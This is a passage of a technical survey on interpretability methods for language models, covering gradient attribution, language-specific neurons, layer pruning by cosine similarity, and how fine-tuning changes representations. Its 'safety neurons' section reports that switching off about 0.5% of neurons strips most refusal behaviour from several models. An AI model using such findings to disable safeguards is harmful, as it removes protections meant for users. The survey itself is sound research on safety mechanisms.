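$$|a_k \, (w_k \cdot g)| = |a_k| \, \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert \, |\cos\theta|$$

where *g* is the gradient of the metric with respect to the stream leaving the layer, and θ is the angle between *g* and the neuron's output vector. At a given token, *g* is the same for every neuron in the layer, so the two rankings differ only because of the angle. That is a lot to leave out. The stream in a typical seven-billion-parameter model has 4,096 entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions have a cosine of about 1/64.

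Take a stream with only two entries, and suppose that the logit difference rises by 1 for each unit the stream moves along the direction (1, 0). Two invented neurons then compare as follows:

| Neuron | Activation | Output vector | Length of output vector | Score | Direct effect of removal on the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (0, 4) | 4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

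Neuron A ranks higher, but it writes at right angles to the answer direction, so removing it has no direct effect on the logit difference. Removing neuron B lowers the logit difference by 1.5. Neuron A may still matter, because later layers can use what it wrote. If a later neuron multiplies the second entry by 0.9 and writes the result along the answer direction, neuron A contributes 1.8 to the logit difference, more than neuron B's 1.5. Neuron A's score is 2.0 whether or not such a later neuron exists.

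Gradient-based scores can also be computed without correct answers. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) scored the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the log-probability of whichever token the model ranks first. On arithmetic prompts, the top 40 neurons by this score included 61% to 93% of the neurons that an earlier study had linked to arithmetic by a different method.

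### Query, key and value neurons

Attention has no exact shortcut of this kind for queries and keys, because they act through the softmax. The attention score between two tokens is the sum, over dimensions, of the query entry times the key entry. If the query is (2, 1) and the key is (3, 4), the score is 6 + 4 = 10, and removing the first query dimension leaves 4. Zhao and colleagues subtract the missing products for all pairs of tokens, recompute the softmax, and measure how far the attention weights moved:

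$$\text{Imp}(k) \approx \left\lVert \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top} - \Delta_k}{\sqrt{d}}\right) - \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) \right\rVert_2$$

Here *Q* and *K* hold the queries and keys for all tokens, *d* is their dimension, and Δ<sub>k</sub> contains the products that dimension *k* contributes. The calculation runs for all dimensions in parallel. Removing a key dimension deletes the same products as removing the matching query dimension, so the two dimensions get the same score.

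The approximation assumes that larger changes in attention go with larger changes in the layer's output, which may not hold because the output also depends on the value vectors. Suppose attention to two tokens shifts from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, a change of length 0.57. If the tokens have identical value vectors, the head's output stays the same. If their value vectors differ by a vector of length 10, the output moves by 4. AtP\*, a correction to attribution patching, also recomputes the softmax, but it then multiplies each change in attention by the metric's gradient, so a shift that doesn't affect the answer adds little to the score.

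Query and key scores are also in different units from MLP scores. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so removing a neuron can move them by at most √2, while an MLP neuron's contribution has no upper limit. Using the same threshold for both would compare different quantities, which makes it hard to say whether a capability depends more on attention or on the MLPs.

Value dimensions don't pass through the softmax, so Zhao and colleagues score them with the same kind of product as MLP neurons. This product leaves out how the MLP in the same layer responds to the changed residual stream, although the original definition includes that response.

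### From scores to a set of neurons

Zhao and colleagues assign a neuron to a language only if it scores above a threshold on every document in a corpus of that language. A high score on one French text could reflect the topic, the punctuation or simply that the model is processing text.

This rule is very strict with a large corpus, and the study's corpus had at least 20,000 documents per language. If a neuron has a 99.9% chance of passing on each document, independently of the others, its chance of passing on all 20,000 is about two in a billion. The rule therefore favours neurons that are strongly active on nearly everything in the language and misses neurons for features that only some texts contain. More seriously, a neuron that is strongly active on every French text may be just as active on every English one.

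As with gradient scores, the remedy is to subtract the neurons that also rank high on control text. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia as the control text and called the neurons that scored high on it foundation neurons. They left these out when they fine-tuned a model's safety neurons, so that later training on mathematics would not damage safety by changing neurons that served both purposes. After the mathematics training, Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 41% of harmful requests if they had left out the foundation neurons, and to 72% if they had not.

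In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) called a neuron "shared" if it passed the threshold in all six languages they studied, and "exclusive" to a language if it passed in that language but not in all six. "Exclusive" is too strong, because a neuron that passes in five languages counts as exclusive to each of them.

### Switching off 0.13% of the neurons

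Zhao and colleagues tested their language neurons in two models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They switched off the neurons selected for a language, about 0.13% of the total, and had the model summarise news articles in that language. As a control, they switched off the same number of random neurons. The scores measure word overlap with a reference summary:

| Model | Neurons switched off | French | Chinese | Spanish | Russian | Average |
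|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | None | 14.2 | 61.1 | 10.4 | 20.8 | 26.6 |
| Vicuna | Random | 14.1 | 61.6 | 10.4 | 20.8 | 26.7 |
| Vicuna | Selected | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Mistral | None | 15.2 | 56.4 | 10.6 | 21.0 | 25.8 |
| Mistral | Random | 15.4 | 55.9 | 10.2 | 21.2 | 25.7 |
| Mistral | Selected | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The control shows that removing 0.13% of neurons at random doesn't ruin the summaries, so the score clearly finds neurons that the models need. But the control doesn't show that these neurons are specific to a language. The procedure selects neurons that make large contributions to the stream, while most random neurons make small ones, so removing the selected neurons should do more damage on almost any task. The experiment also didn't test English summaries, which might have collapsed too.

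Zhao and colleagues did measure English in other experiments, where they switched off only the selected neurons in certain layers. These are some of the results for Vicuna, as percentages of correct answers before and after:

| Selected neurons switched off | Test | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Reading comprehension | 57.5 → 56.5 | 53.9 → 46.0 |
| Middle layers | Reading comprehension | 57.5 → 40.9 | 53.9 → 38.6 |
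| Attention in middle layers | Common-sense questions | 57.8 → 33.7 | 39.5 → 30.3 |

In the early layers, removing the neurons selected for other languages had little effect on performance in English. In the middle layers, removing them hurt performance in English about as much as in the languages they were selected for, and on common-sense questions it hurt English more. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models convert other languages into English-like representations early on and reason with those. If so, many of the middle-layer neurons are not specific to any of the other languages, even though they were selected using text in those languages.

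The early-layer result probably looks somewhat better than it should, because Zhao and colleagues chose the number of early layers by its effect on the Chinese version of the same reading test. Switching off the neurons lowered Vicuna's Chinese score by 10.6 points with eight layers and by 0.4 with six.

Removing random neurons can also do harm. When Zhao and colleagues removed random neurons only from Mistral's middle layers, accuracy on English mathematics problems fell from 46.0% to 39.2%. Removing the same number of selected neurons from those layers lowered it to 38.2%, so nearly all of the damage to English came from the neurons' location and number. In the other languages, removing the selected neurons did more harm, leaving accuracy at 18.4%, compared with 24.0% for the random ones. A random control should therefore have the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set.

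### Neurons that every task needs

Switching off a small set of neurons can do far more damage than switching off a random set, even if those neurons aren't specific to any one capability. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that were highly active on all of four prompts, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks. They found 90 such neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or 0.0072% of the total. Switching them off reduced accuracy to zero on all four kinds of test, while switching off 90 random neurons changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points. When they repeated the search with entirely different prompts, they found nearly the same neurons.

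*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which masking three neurons out of more than 1.1 billion made a 72-billion-parameter model collapse. If neurons like these were selected using a French corpus, switching them off would destroy the model's French summaries, and comparing them with randomly chosen neurons would wrongly suggest that they were specific to French.

Chen and colleagues found evidence that the score selects many general neurons. They applied it to 20 models and measured how much perplexity rose when they switched off shared or exclusive neurons. Both kinds raised it more than the usual control, random sets of the same size, which had little effect. In older models, such as the Qwen1.5 series, shared and exclusive neurons were about equally important. In the newer Qwen2.5 series, removing the shared neurons raised perplexity in every language, often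 by several orders of magnitude more than removing the exclusive ones did. The label "language-specific" therefore seems to fit the neurons the score selects less well in newer models.

Zhao and colleagues had considered this objection in 2024. When they switched off Mistral's language neurons outside the middle layers' attention blocks, accuracy on mathematics fell by 8.0 points in the other languages and did not change in English. It still fell by 6.1 points in the other languages when they left on the neurons that also appeared in the English set. Most of the effect therefore came from neurons that the procedure had not selected for English, at least in those parts of this model.

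#### Testing each set on the other languages

Comparing languages with each other is more informative than using random neurons. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) recorded how often each MLP neuron had a positive activation on text in each of seven languages, then selected neurons that were often active in one or two languages and seldom in the others. Unlike the score of Zhao and colleagues, this measure doesn't account for how large the activation is or what the neuron adds to the hidden representation, but it does select neurons by comparing languages.

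They switched off each language's neurons in turn and measured the damage in all the languages. Most of the damage was to the language whose neurons were switched off. In LLaMA-2-70B, for example, removing the Chinese neurons lowered the quality of Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 on a ten-point scale, but that of Vietnamese answers only from 3.70 to 3.64. The separation was weaker between related languages: removing the French neurons lowered Spanish from 3.51 to 2.29, almost as much as removing the Spanish neurons did. A variant that scored neurons by the average size of their activation, rather than by how often it was positive, was less selective, which is another reason for caution about scores based on size.

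However, more selective neurons can have a smaller effect on performance. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) looked for neurons specific to programming languages in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off the Python neurons chosen by an ablation-based method cut performance by 82.9%, compared with 7.7% for those chosen by the method of Tang and colleagues. The larger drop shows that the neurons matter more, but it doesn't by itself show that they are more specific to Python. Removing the neurons shared by all the programming languages cut performance to zero in all of them.

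*CRANE* (2026) combines the two requirements in one score, the harmonic mean of damage to the target language and preservation of the other languages. A harmonic mean is low if either term is low, so a set of neurons scores badly if it damages every language or has no effect. By this standard, the paper describes the neurons it finds as selective for a language but not exclusive to it.

### Safety-related neurons

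In their 2025 safety paper, Zhao and colleagues used the same score to look for neurons that help a model refuse harmful requests, keeping those that scored above a threshold on every one of a set of harmful queries. Switching off these neurons, about 0.5% of the total, removed most of the safety behaviour of three models, while switching off random neurons had little effect. They also tested general knowledge and mathematics, which had no equivalent in the language experiment. Llama2-7B-Chat's average on these tests fell only from 36.5 to 34.8, compared with 35.6 for the random control. This is much better evidence that the neurons are specific to safety than the random control alone. Their finding that 77% of the safety neurons in that model were in attention is less secure, because attention and MLP scores are in different units.

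Researchers in 2026 added contrasting prompts to the method and extended it to more languages. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) scored attention neurons on harmful queries the model had refused and ordinary queries it had answered. In each layer, they kept neurons that ranked in the top 3% for the harmful queries but not for the ordinary ones. The two top-3% lists overlapped by more than 90%, so without this exclusion most of the "safety neurons" would have been general ones. At most 0.3% of the neurons remained, and many of these may have ranked just outside the top 3% for ordinary queries.

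Switching off the remaining neurons weakened safety in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B far more than switching off an equal number of random ones. The neurons that a language shared with English also affected safety in that language, but less than the language's full set did. The harmful queries came with refusals and the ordinary ones with normal answers, so the method could also select neurons that produce the wording of a refusal but play no part in recognising harm. Other researchers look for safety neurons by comparing a model before and after alignment training.

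Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model sometimes identifies a request as harmful in its reasoning and then answers it anyway, especially in languages with less training data. To find neurons that carry safety information from the reasoning to the answer, the researchers ran each harmful query with reasoning on and with it off. They measured how much the representations of the answer's tokens moved when they removed each attention neuron, and kept the neurons that were in the top 3% with reasoning on but not in the top 3% with it off.

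The control neurons matched the selected ones in number and in distribution over layers. In both models tested, switching off the selected neurons weakened safety much more than switching off the control neurons. However, a model usually writes a different answer when it reasons first, so some neurons may have ranked higher because of the new wording rather than because they carry information from the reasoning.

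A training experiment in the same paper shows why a control needs more than one measurement. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained only the selected neurons to make the answer consistent with the reasoning, and for comparison did the same with an equal number of random neurons. Training either set greatly reduced harmful answers, with only a small advantage for the selected neurons. But Qwen3-8B, which refused 4.4% of safe requests before training, refused 6.4% after the selected neurons were trained and 52.0% after the random ones were.

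## Representation change between layers and between prompts

Researchers can compare the representations a model already produces, without switching off neurons. Comparing the vector that enters a layer with the vector that leaves it gives a score for how much the layer changes the representation. Comparing the vectors that each layer produces for two contrasting prompts shows at what depth their representations diverge. Both comparisons require only ordinary forward passes.

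### A layer's input and output

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced a layer score called block influence. For layer *l*, it is

$$\text{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x^{l}\cdot x^{l+1}}{\lVert x^{l}\rVert\,\lVert x^{l+1}\rVert}\right]$$

where *x*<sup>l</sup> is the residual stream entering the layer, *x*<sup>l+1</sup> is the stream leaving it, and the average runs over the tokens of some sample text. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so a layer that leaves the stream's direction unchanged scores 0.

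Suppose the stream has length 10 and a layer adds a perpendicular update of length 1. The new length is √101, or about 10.05, so the cosine is 10/10.05 = 0.995 and the layer scores 0.005. Suppose also that the right and wrong answers were tied before this layer, and that the update points in the direction that favours the right one. If later layers don't change the difference between the two answers, this layer determines which one the model gives. An update of the same length in the opposite direction would also score 0.005, but the model would give the wrong answer.

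For a small perpendicular update, the score (one minus the cosine similarity) is about half the square of the update's length relative to the residual stream, so even fairly large updates score low. *FoldGPT* (2024) found cosines above 0.9 for most intermediate layers and concluded that these layers play a minimal role. But a perpendicular update can be 48% as long as the stream before the cosine falls to 0.9. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) labels layers "idle" when the similarity exceeds 95%, a threshold that a perpendicular update reaches only when it is about a third as long as the stream.

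Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used the angle itself:

$$d(x^{l}, x^{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^{l}\cdot x^{l+n}}{\lVert x^{l}\rVert\,\lVert x^{l+n}\rVert}\right)$$

Gromov and colleagues measured angular distance only at the last token of each text, because only that token's vector depends on the whole text. In the example above, the angle is 5.7 degrees and the angular distance is 0.032. On a single token, the two measures always rank layers in the same order. The more important difference is that Gromov and colleagues compared streams *n* layers apart and removed the block of *n* consecutive layers with the smallest distance. Updates within a block can cancel, so a block can have a distance near zero even if each of its layers noticeably changes the stream's direction.

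### What happened when researchers removed low-scoring layers

Men and colleagues removed the nine layers with the lowest block influence from Llama-2-7B, which has 32, and did no further training:

| Test | Full model | Nine layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 71.6 | 74.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 71.3 | 53.0 |
| XSum (writing summaries) | 19.4 | 0.7 |

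The pruned model could still answer exam questions but could hardly write a summary. In a version with compressed weights, removing nine layers raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8 but left the MMLU score unchanged. Men and colleagues noticed that performance fell most on tasks that require generating text and suggested that errors accumulate, but they still described the layers as redundant.

Gromov and colleagues removed up to about half the layers of Llama-2-70B, with a little fine-tuning to repair the damage, before its MMLU accuracy collapsed. Performance on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell as soon as they removed any layers. They proposed that shallow layers store knowledge and that deeper layers matter for reasoning.

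These experiments give only limited support to the score itself. With fine-tuning, Gromov and colleagues got almost the same results without measuring distances, by removing the deepest layers except the last. The distances did help when there was no fine-tuning.

### How well the score predicts the damage

In principle, a layer can have a very low block influence score and still be essential. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any set of distinct inputs and any small score, one can construct a transformer that answers every input correctly but gets every one wrong without its lowest-scoring layer. In the construction, that layer makes a slight change that later layers amplify. Other layers score higher because they make large changes in dimensions that don't affect the answer.

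The proof shows only that such a model can exist. To find out whether trained models are like this, Hinostroza and colleagues removed each of the middle 28 layers in turn from three models, tested each reduced model on ten datasets, and compared the change in accuracy with the cosine score. The correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Higher scores went with larger losses in accuracy, but the score accounted for only about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation. They left out the first two and last two layers, which were obviously important, so these figures cover the layers for which a researcher would most need a score.

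Layer 16 of OLMo had a very low score, but removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average. The score also ranked layers in much the same order on every dataset, even though removing OLMo's layer 14 lowered accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and about 1% on a programming one. This is a serious weakness for locating a capability, because the score can't be used to identify the layers that one task needs.

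Hinostroza and colleagues also removed a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B, choosing layers separately for each of eight tests:

| How they chose the layers | Mean accuracy | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layers removed | 70.0 | 65.1 | 78.9 |
| Measured loss of accuracy | 67.5 | 63.0 | 71.5 |
| Cosine score | 59.5 | 44.1 | 69.5 |
| Gradient estimate | 52.4 | 25.0 | 62.7 |

The gradient estimate did worse than the cosine score and left MMLU accuracy at chance, probably because removing a whole layer is too large a change for a first-order estimate. Measuring accuracy directly worked best when the calibration data resembled the test. When Hinostroza and colleagues calibrated on general web text, the mean fell to 50.2, below the cosine score's usual 60.

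Pruning by cosine score took about nine minutes on average, while pruning by measured accuracy, recalculated after every removal, took 4.6 hours. Ranking 32 layers once by accuracy takes only 32 times as many forward passes as ranking them by cosine score, so researchers can usually measure accuracy directly.

#### What later layers do with a small change

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how much a layer's output depends on the layer before it. If *g*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the update that layer *i* adds to a stream *x*, then skipping layer *i* changes the update of a later layer *j* by

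$$\delta_{ij}(x) = g_j(x + g_i(x)) - g_j(x)$$

In seven trained models, this change was typically 52% to 80% as long as the later layer's normal update. At the earliest checkpoints, it was 30% to 43% as long. Layers evidently rely heavily on the previous layer's update, even when that update changes the direction of the residual stream only slightly.

Kim and Lim also found that pairs of layers with more similar representations tended to depend on each other less, so similarity contains some information about interaction. Choosing layers to remove by similarity or by interaction often led to similar choices in the Pythia models, but the choices diverged in Amber-7B.

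High similarity between representations doesn't mean that a layer is safe to remove. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of representations are arranged and ignores rotation and uniform scaling. Removing the layer of Qwen3-8B chosen using CKA raised perplexity by 9.6%. The increase was only 2.5% when Garcia instead removed a layer that could swap places with another without much effect on the model's output.

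### Retrieval, reasoning and long answers

Pruning by scores that favour removing deep layers does the least harm to simple retrieval. Song and colleagues removed one layer at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and tested whether it could still find the value that belongs to a given key. Accuracy fell by up to 80 percentage points when they removed one of the first few layers, but stayed nearly perfect when they removed a later one.

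Reasoning depends on layers throughout the model. Song and colleagues found that removing certain individual layers of Qwen3-8B, including layers 6, 23 and 35, substantially reduced GSM8K performance, by more than 50 points in the worst cases. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) also reports that a few layers account for most of the damage to mathematical performance, and that these layers stay the same after post-training.

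Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested block influence on tasks that require written answers. They used this score to choose a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers to remove, then fine-tuned the pruned model on answers generated by the original model. The pruned model recovered about 90% of the original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks such as mathematics, programming and summarisation.

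Accumulated errors explain part of this gap. If pruning adds a fatal error at one token in a thousand, 99.9% of one-token answers avoid such an error, but only 1.8% of 4,000-token answers do. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, saw a similar contrast when they pruned Qwen3-8B by block influence. Its MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on AIME problems, which take thousands of tokens of reasoning, was near zero after they removed a tenth of the layers. Giving the model more reasoning tokens still improved its performance with one layer removed, but helped little with two or three removed, and fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions did not then restore the lost ability.

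Pruning also damages performance on tasks scored on a single token. Shrestha and colleagues gave models 200 short arithmetic problems, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of each answer. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama substantially lowered accuracy, even though errors could not accumulate over a long answer.

### Why deep layers look alike

The residual stream is a running sum, so its direction becomes harder to change as the sum grows. Suppose every layer adds an update of the same length, perpendicular to all earlier ones. After *l* layers, the cosine between the stream and its next value is

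$$\cos = \sqrt{\frac{l}{l+1}}$$

The third layer would score 0.18, the eleventh 0.05 and the thirty-first 0.016, even though each adds the same amount of new material. Men and colleagues derived a similar pattern for newly initialised models and used it to explain why deep layers might be redundant. Their derivation can equally be read as evidence that the score depends on depth.

The lower score partly reflects a real effect, because layer normalisation makes an update of fixed length change the next block's input less when the stream is long. But the next block may still be very sensitive to a small change in that direction. Cosine also ignores changes in length. A layer that doubles the stream's length without changing its direction scores 0, even though it halves the relative size of every later update of a given length.

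*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) tests whether high similarity between layers is a sign that some are unused. It compares all pairs of layers in sixteen models using centered kernel alignment (CKA) and combines the results into an "effective depth". The effective depth equals the number of layers if the residual streams at different layers are unrelated, and 1 if they all match. If every layer adds a perpendicular update of equal size, the effective depth is below 2, however many layers the model has.

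Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, had an effective depth of about 1.5, compared with about 1.1 for the same architecture with random weights. High similarity between layers therefore results largely from adding updates to a stream, and isn't enough to show that training left layers idle. Still, most trained models had a lower effective depth than perpendicular updates would give, which Gahtan and colleagues attribute mainly to correlated updates.

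### The same layer on two prompts

A low score at least tells a researcher that a layer hardly turned the stream on the sampled text. To find out where the model distinguishes two inputs, researchers compare the same layer on a clean and a corrupted prompt:

$$D_l = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x^{l}_{\text{clean}} - x^{l}_{\text{corrupted}}\rVert$$

The distance between the two prompts' vectors is averaged over prompt pairs at a chosen token position. Suppose the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" have the same number of tokens. Their vectors differ at the landmark's name before the first layer because the tokens differ, but the vectors at the final "in" start out identical and separate only as attention brings in information about the landmark. The depth at which the prompts separate therefore depends on the position, and averaging the distance over all positions mixes these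 cases.

The first nonzero distance isn't very informative either, because almost any change to a prompt slightly affects every later position. A better test is whether prompts that share the property of interest are closer to each other than to prompts that don't share it. For example, prompts about two landmarks in Paris should become closer to each other than to a prompt about a landmark in Rome at the depth where the city matters.

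*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) used this kind of comparison on visual grid puzzles. In Qwen3.5-27B, early layers grouped puzzles mainly by grid layout, and later layers grouped them more by the action needed to solve them. Controlling for how similar the grids looked greatly reduced the grouping by action in early and late layers, but less so in middle layers. Without that control, researchers would have been more likely to locate the distinction between actions in the late layers.

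Prompts that lead to different wording pose a similar problem. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared each layer's representations when a model answered quickly and when it reasoned at length, using two models. CKA similarity stayed high in the lower layers and fell in the higher ones, so the paper infers that knowledge retrieval occurs mostly in lower layers and reasoning in higher ones. But the higher layers also prepare the next word, and a model reasoning at length usually writes different words from one answering quickly. Differences from earlier layers also remain in the residual stream unless something removes them, so a large distance at layer 25 may have arisen at layer 10. Comparing each layer's update on the two prompts, instead of the accumulated stream, would help separate new differences from those carried over from earlier layers.

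### Vector length and outlier dimensions

Raw distances can grow with depth simply because the vectors get longer. Two vectors of length 10 at an angle of 10 degrees are 1.7 apart. If both grow to length 100 and the angle stays the same, they are 17 apart, but their cosine similarity hasn't changed.

Cosine similarity is insensitive to changes in small dimensions when another dimension is very large on every prompt. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, although they differ completely in the last two entries. If these were a layer's input and output, the layer's change score, one minus the cosine, would be only 0.0001. Raw distance can also mislead if the large entry varies for an unrelated reason. A change from 100 to 90 in the first entry would contribute far more to the distance than the other two entries together.

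Subtracting the average vector at each layer, as *ConceptARC at Scale* does, removes what all the prompts share. If the average over many prompts is (100, 0.5, 0.5), the two vectors become (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which point in opposite directions. Each common adjustment has its own drawback:

| Adjustment | What it removes | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by length, or using cosine | Growth in vector length | A large constant entry can hide other differences |
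| Subtracting the layer's average | Whatever the prompts share | The result depends on which prompts supply the average |
| Giving every dimension the same spread | Dominance by a few dimensions | Dimensions that the model hardly uses count as much as the rest |
| Removing the directions that vary most | Large variation unrelated to the task | The task distinction may be one of those directions |

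Single tokens can also be outliers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gahtan and colleagues found that the first token's vector grows to about 310 times the normal length at layer 2. In an average over a 200-token text, such a vector can outweigh all the others combined. The first token is usually a marker that begins every text, and it can't attend to later tokens, so its vector contains no information about the task.

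Such outliers can reverse a conclusion. By default, Gemma-3-12B was the only one of the sixteen models whose layers looked less alike than perpendicular updates would make them. This exception disappeared under every control that Gahtan and colleagues tried, including giving every token's vector the same length before averaging. They recommend using these controls to test how sensitive a result is, rather than treating any one of them as the correct way to measure.

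### Where a distinction appears and what produces it

Even a well-normalised distance shows only that a distinction is present at some depth and position. The layer where it appears may have copied it from another position. In the landmark example, early layers might identify the city at the tokens of the landmark's name, and a later attention head might move the result to the final token. The distance at the final token would then rise at that head's layer. As in patching, a layer that does the same necessary work on both prompts may go undetected. The model may also represent a difference that it never uses for the answer.

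Finding out whether the model uses the distinction requires an intervention. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) studies how a model represents the results of sums presented as text or as images. The result became easy to read from the representations in the middle-to-late layers. Patching activations in layers 42 to 45, at the last position before the model responds, strongly influenced the answer. The answer therefore depends on the state there, though earlier layers may have computed that state.

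## Whether the parts that fine-tuning changes most are the parts that matter most

Researchers look for where a model acquired a new ability by running the same inputs through it before and after fine-tuning and finding the parts whose activations differ most. This would be an easy way to locate the ability if the parts that changed most were also the parts it depends on. Studies that compare whole layers mostly suggest that these are different parts, but the best-known study of single neurons suggests that they are often the same.

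### Measuring the difference between two versions of a model

Fine-tuning can rotate the vectors in a layer without changing how the inputs relate to each other. A plain distance would count this as a large change, so researchers usually prefer CKA, which ignores rotation and uniform scaling. At a given layer, they collect one vector per input from each model, subtract each model's average vector, and store the dot product of every pair of inputs in a matrix *K*. In the version that Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) use in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the similarity is

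$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{tr}(K_{\text{base}}K_{\text{tuned}})}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(K_{\text{base}}^{2})\,\text{tr}(K_{\text{tuned}}^{2})}}$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose three prompts lie along a line at 1, −1 and 0 in the base model. If fine-tuning moves them to 2, −2 and 0, CKA is 1. If it moves them to 2, −1 and −1, CKA is 0.75. If it moves them to 1, 1 and −2, so that the two prompts that were furthest apart now coincide, CKA is 0.

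A low CKA doesn't prove that the model works differently, because CKA can change without much change in function. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) cites earlier work showing this, and therefore also reports Procrustes distance, the distance that remains after the best possible rotation. Even with a CKA of 1, the model may stop working if one layer's output rotates and the next layer's weights don't rotate with it.

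For attention, researchers use KL divergence to measure how far each head's attention weights have moved. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, score head *h* in layer *l* by

$$\Delta A_{l,h} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} A^{\text{base}}_{ij}\ln\frac{A^{\text{base}}_{ij}}{A^{\text{tuned}}_{ij}}\right]$$

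where *A*<sub>ij</sub> is the attention that token *i* pays to token *j*, and the average runs over tokens and test examples. A shift from weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.37. There is no upper limit, because the score grows without bound as the tuned model's attention to a token that the base model attended to approaches zero.

Researchers also use the logit lens to score each layer's predictions of the answer before and after fine-tuning. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to get a prediction. If the score rises, the layer may already have contained the answer before fine-tuning, but in a form that the output step couldn't read.

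For single neurons, the natural measure is the typical difference in activation. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, use the root mean square over *T* tokens:

$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_i^{\text{before}}(t) - a_i^{\text{after}}(t)\right)^{2}}$$

A neuron whose activation changes by 0.3 on one token in nine, and not at all on the others, scores 0.1. Both models have to process the same text, or the score would mostly reflect differences in wording, so Chen and colleagues let the earlier model write an answer and then run both models on it. The comparison assumes that each neuron has the same role after training. If training has changed the direction that a neuron writes to the residual stream, equal activations can have different effects.

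### How differences build up across layers

As with two prompts, a difference between two models carries over from one layer to the next, so corresponding layers don't receive the same input. Let *x* be the stream entering layer *l* in the base model, *x*′ the stream entering it in the tuned model, and *g* and *g*′ the updates that the layer's old and new weights produce. The difference between the models after the layer is

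$$d^{l+1} = d^{l} + [g'(x) - g(x)] + [g'(x') - g'(x)]$$

where *d*<sup>l</sup> is the difference on entry. The first bracket is the effect of the layer's new weights. The second is the layer's response to changes made earlier in the model. If training never touched the layer, the first bracket is zero, but the layer's output can still differ greatly between the two models.

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) comes close to isolating this effect with one model, which stores what it learns in a memory table and reads the table at layer 2 of 48. After several training rounds, the model's representations of mathematics text had drifted by 0% at layer 1, 4% at layer 12, 9% at layer 24 and 36% at layer 48. A researcher looking for the largest change would have picked the last layer, although the new information entered at layer 2. Drift can also shrink in later layers. In a version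 of the model trained with LoRA, it fell from 139% at layer 36 to 100% at layer 48 because the later layers partly cancelled it.

Small differences in individual layers can produce a large difference in a model's output. *ViT-AdaLA* (2026) replaces the attention blocks in an image model with a kind that needs less computation and trains each replacement to imitate the original. The errors of the separate layers summed to 0.35, but replacing all the blocks at once produced an error of 2.28 at the output. These errors are measured at different points in the network, so their ratio isn't a precise measure of amplification.

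Late layers usually change most. Billa fine-tuned 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and measured the change at seven depths. The change increased towards the output in 189 of 190 ordinary training runs. In GPT-2 medium, 98% of the total change was at the final layer, compared with 41% in BERT-base. Some tasks are exceptions. *SliceFine* (2025) found that CKA stayed high even in the final layer after fine-tuning on two paraphrase-recognition tasks.

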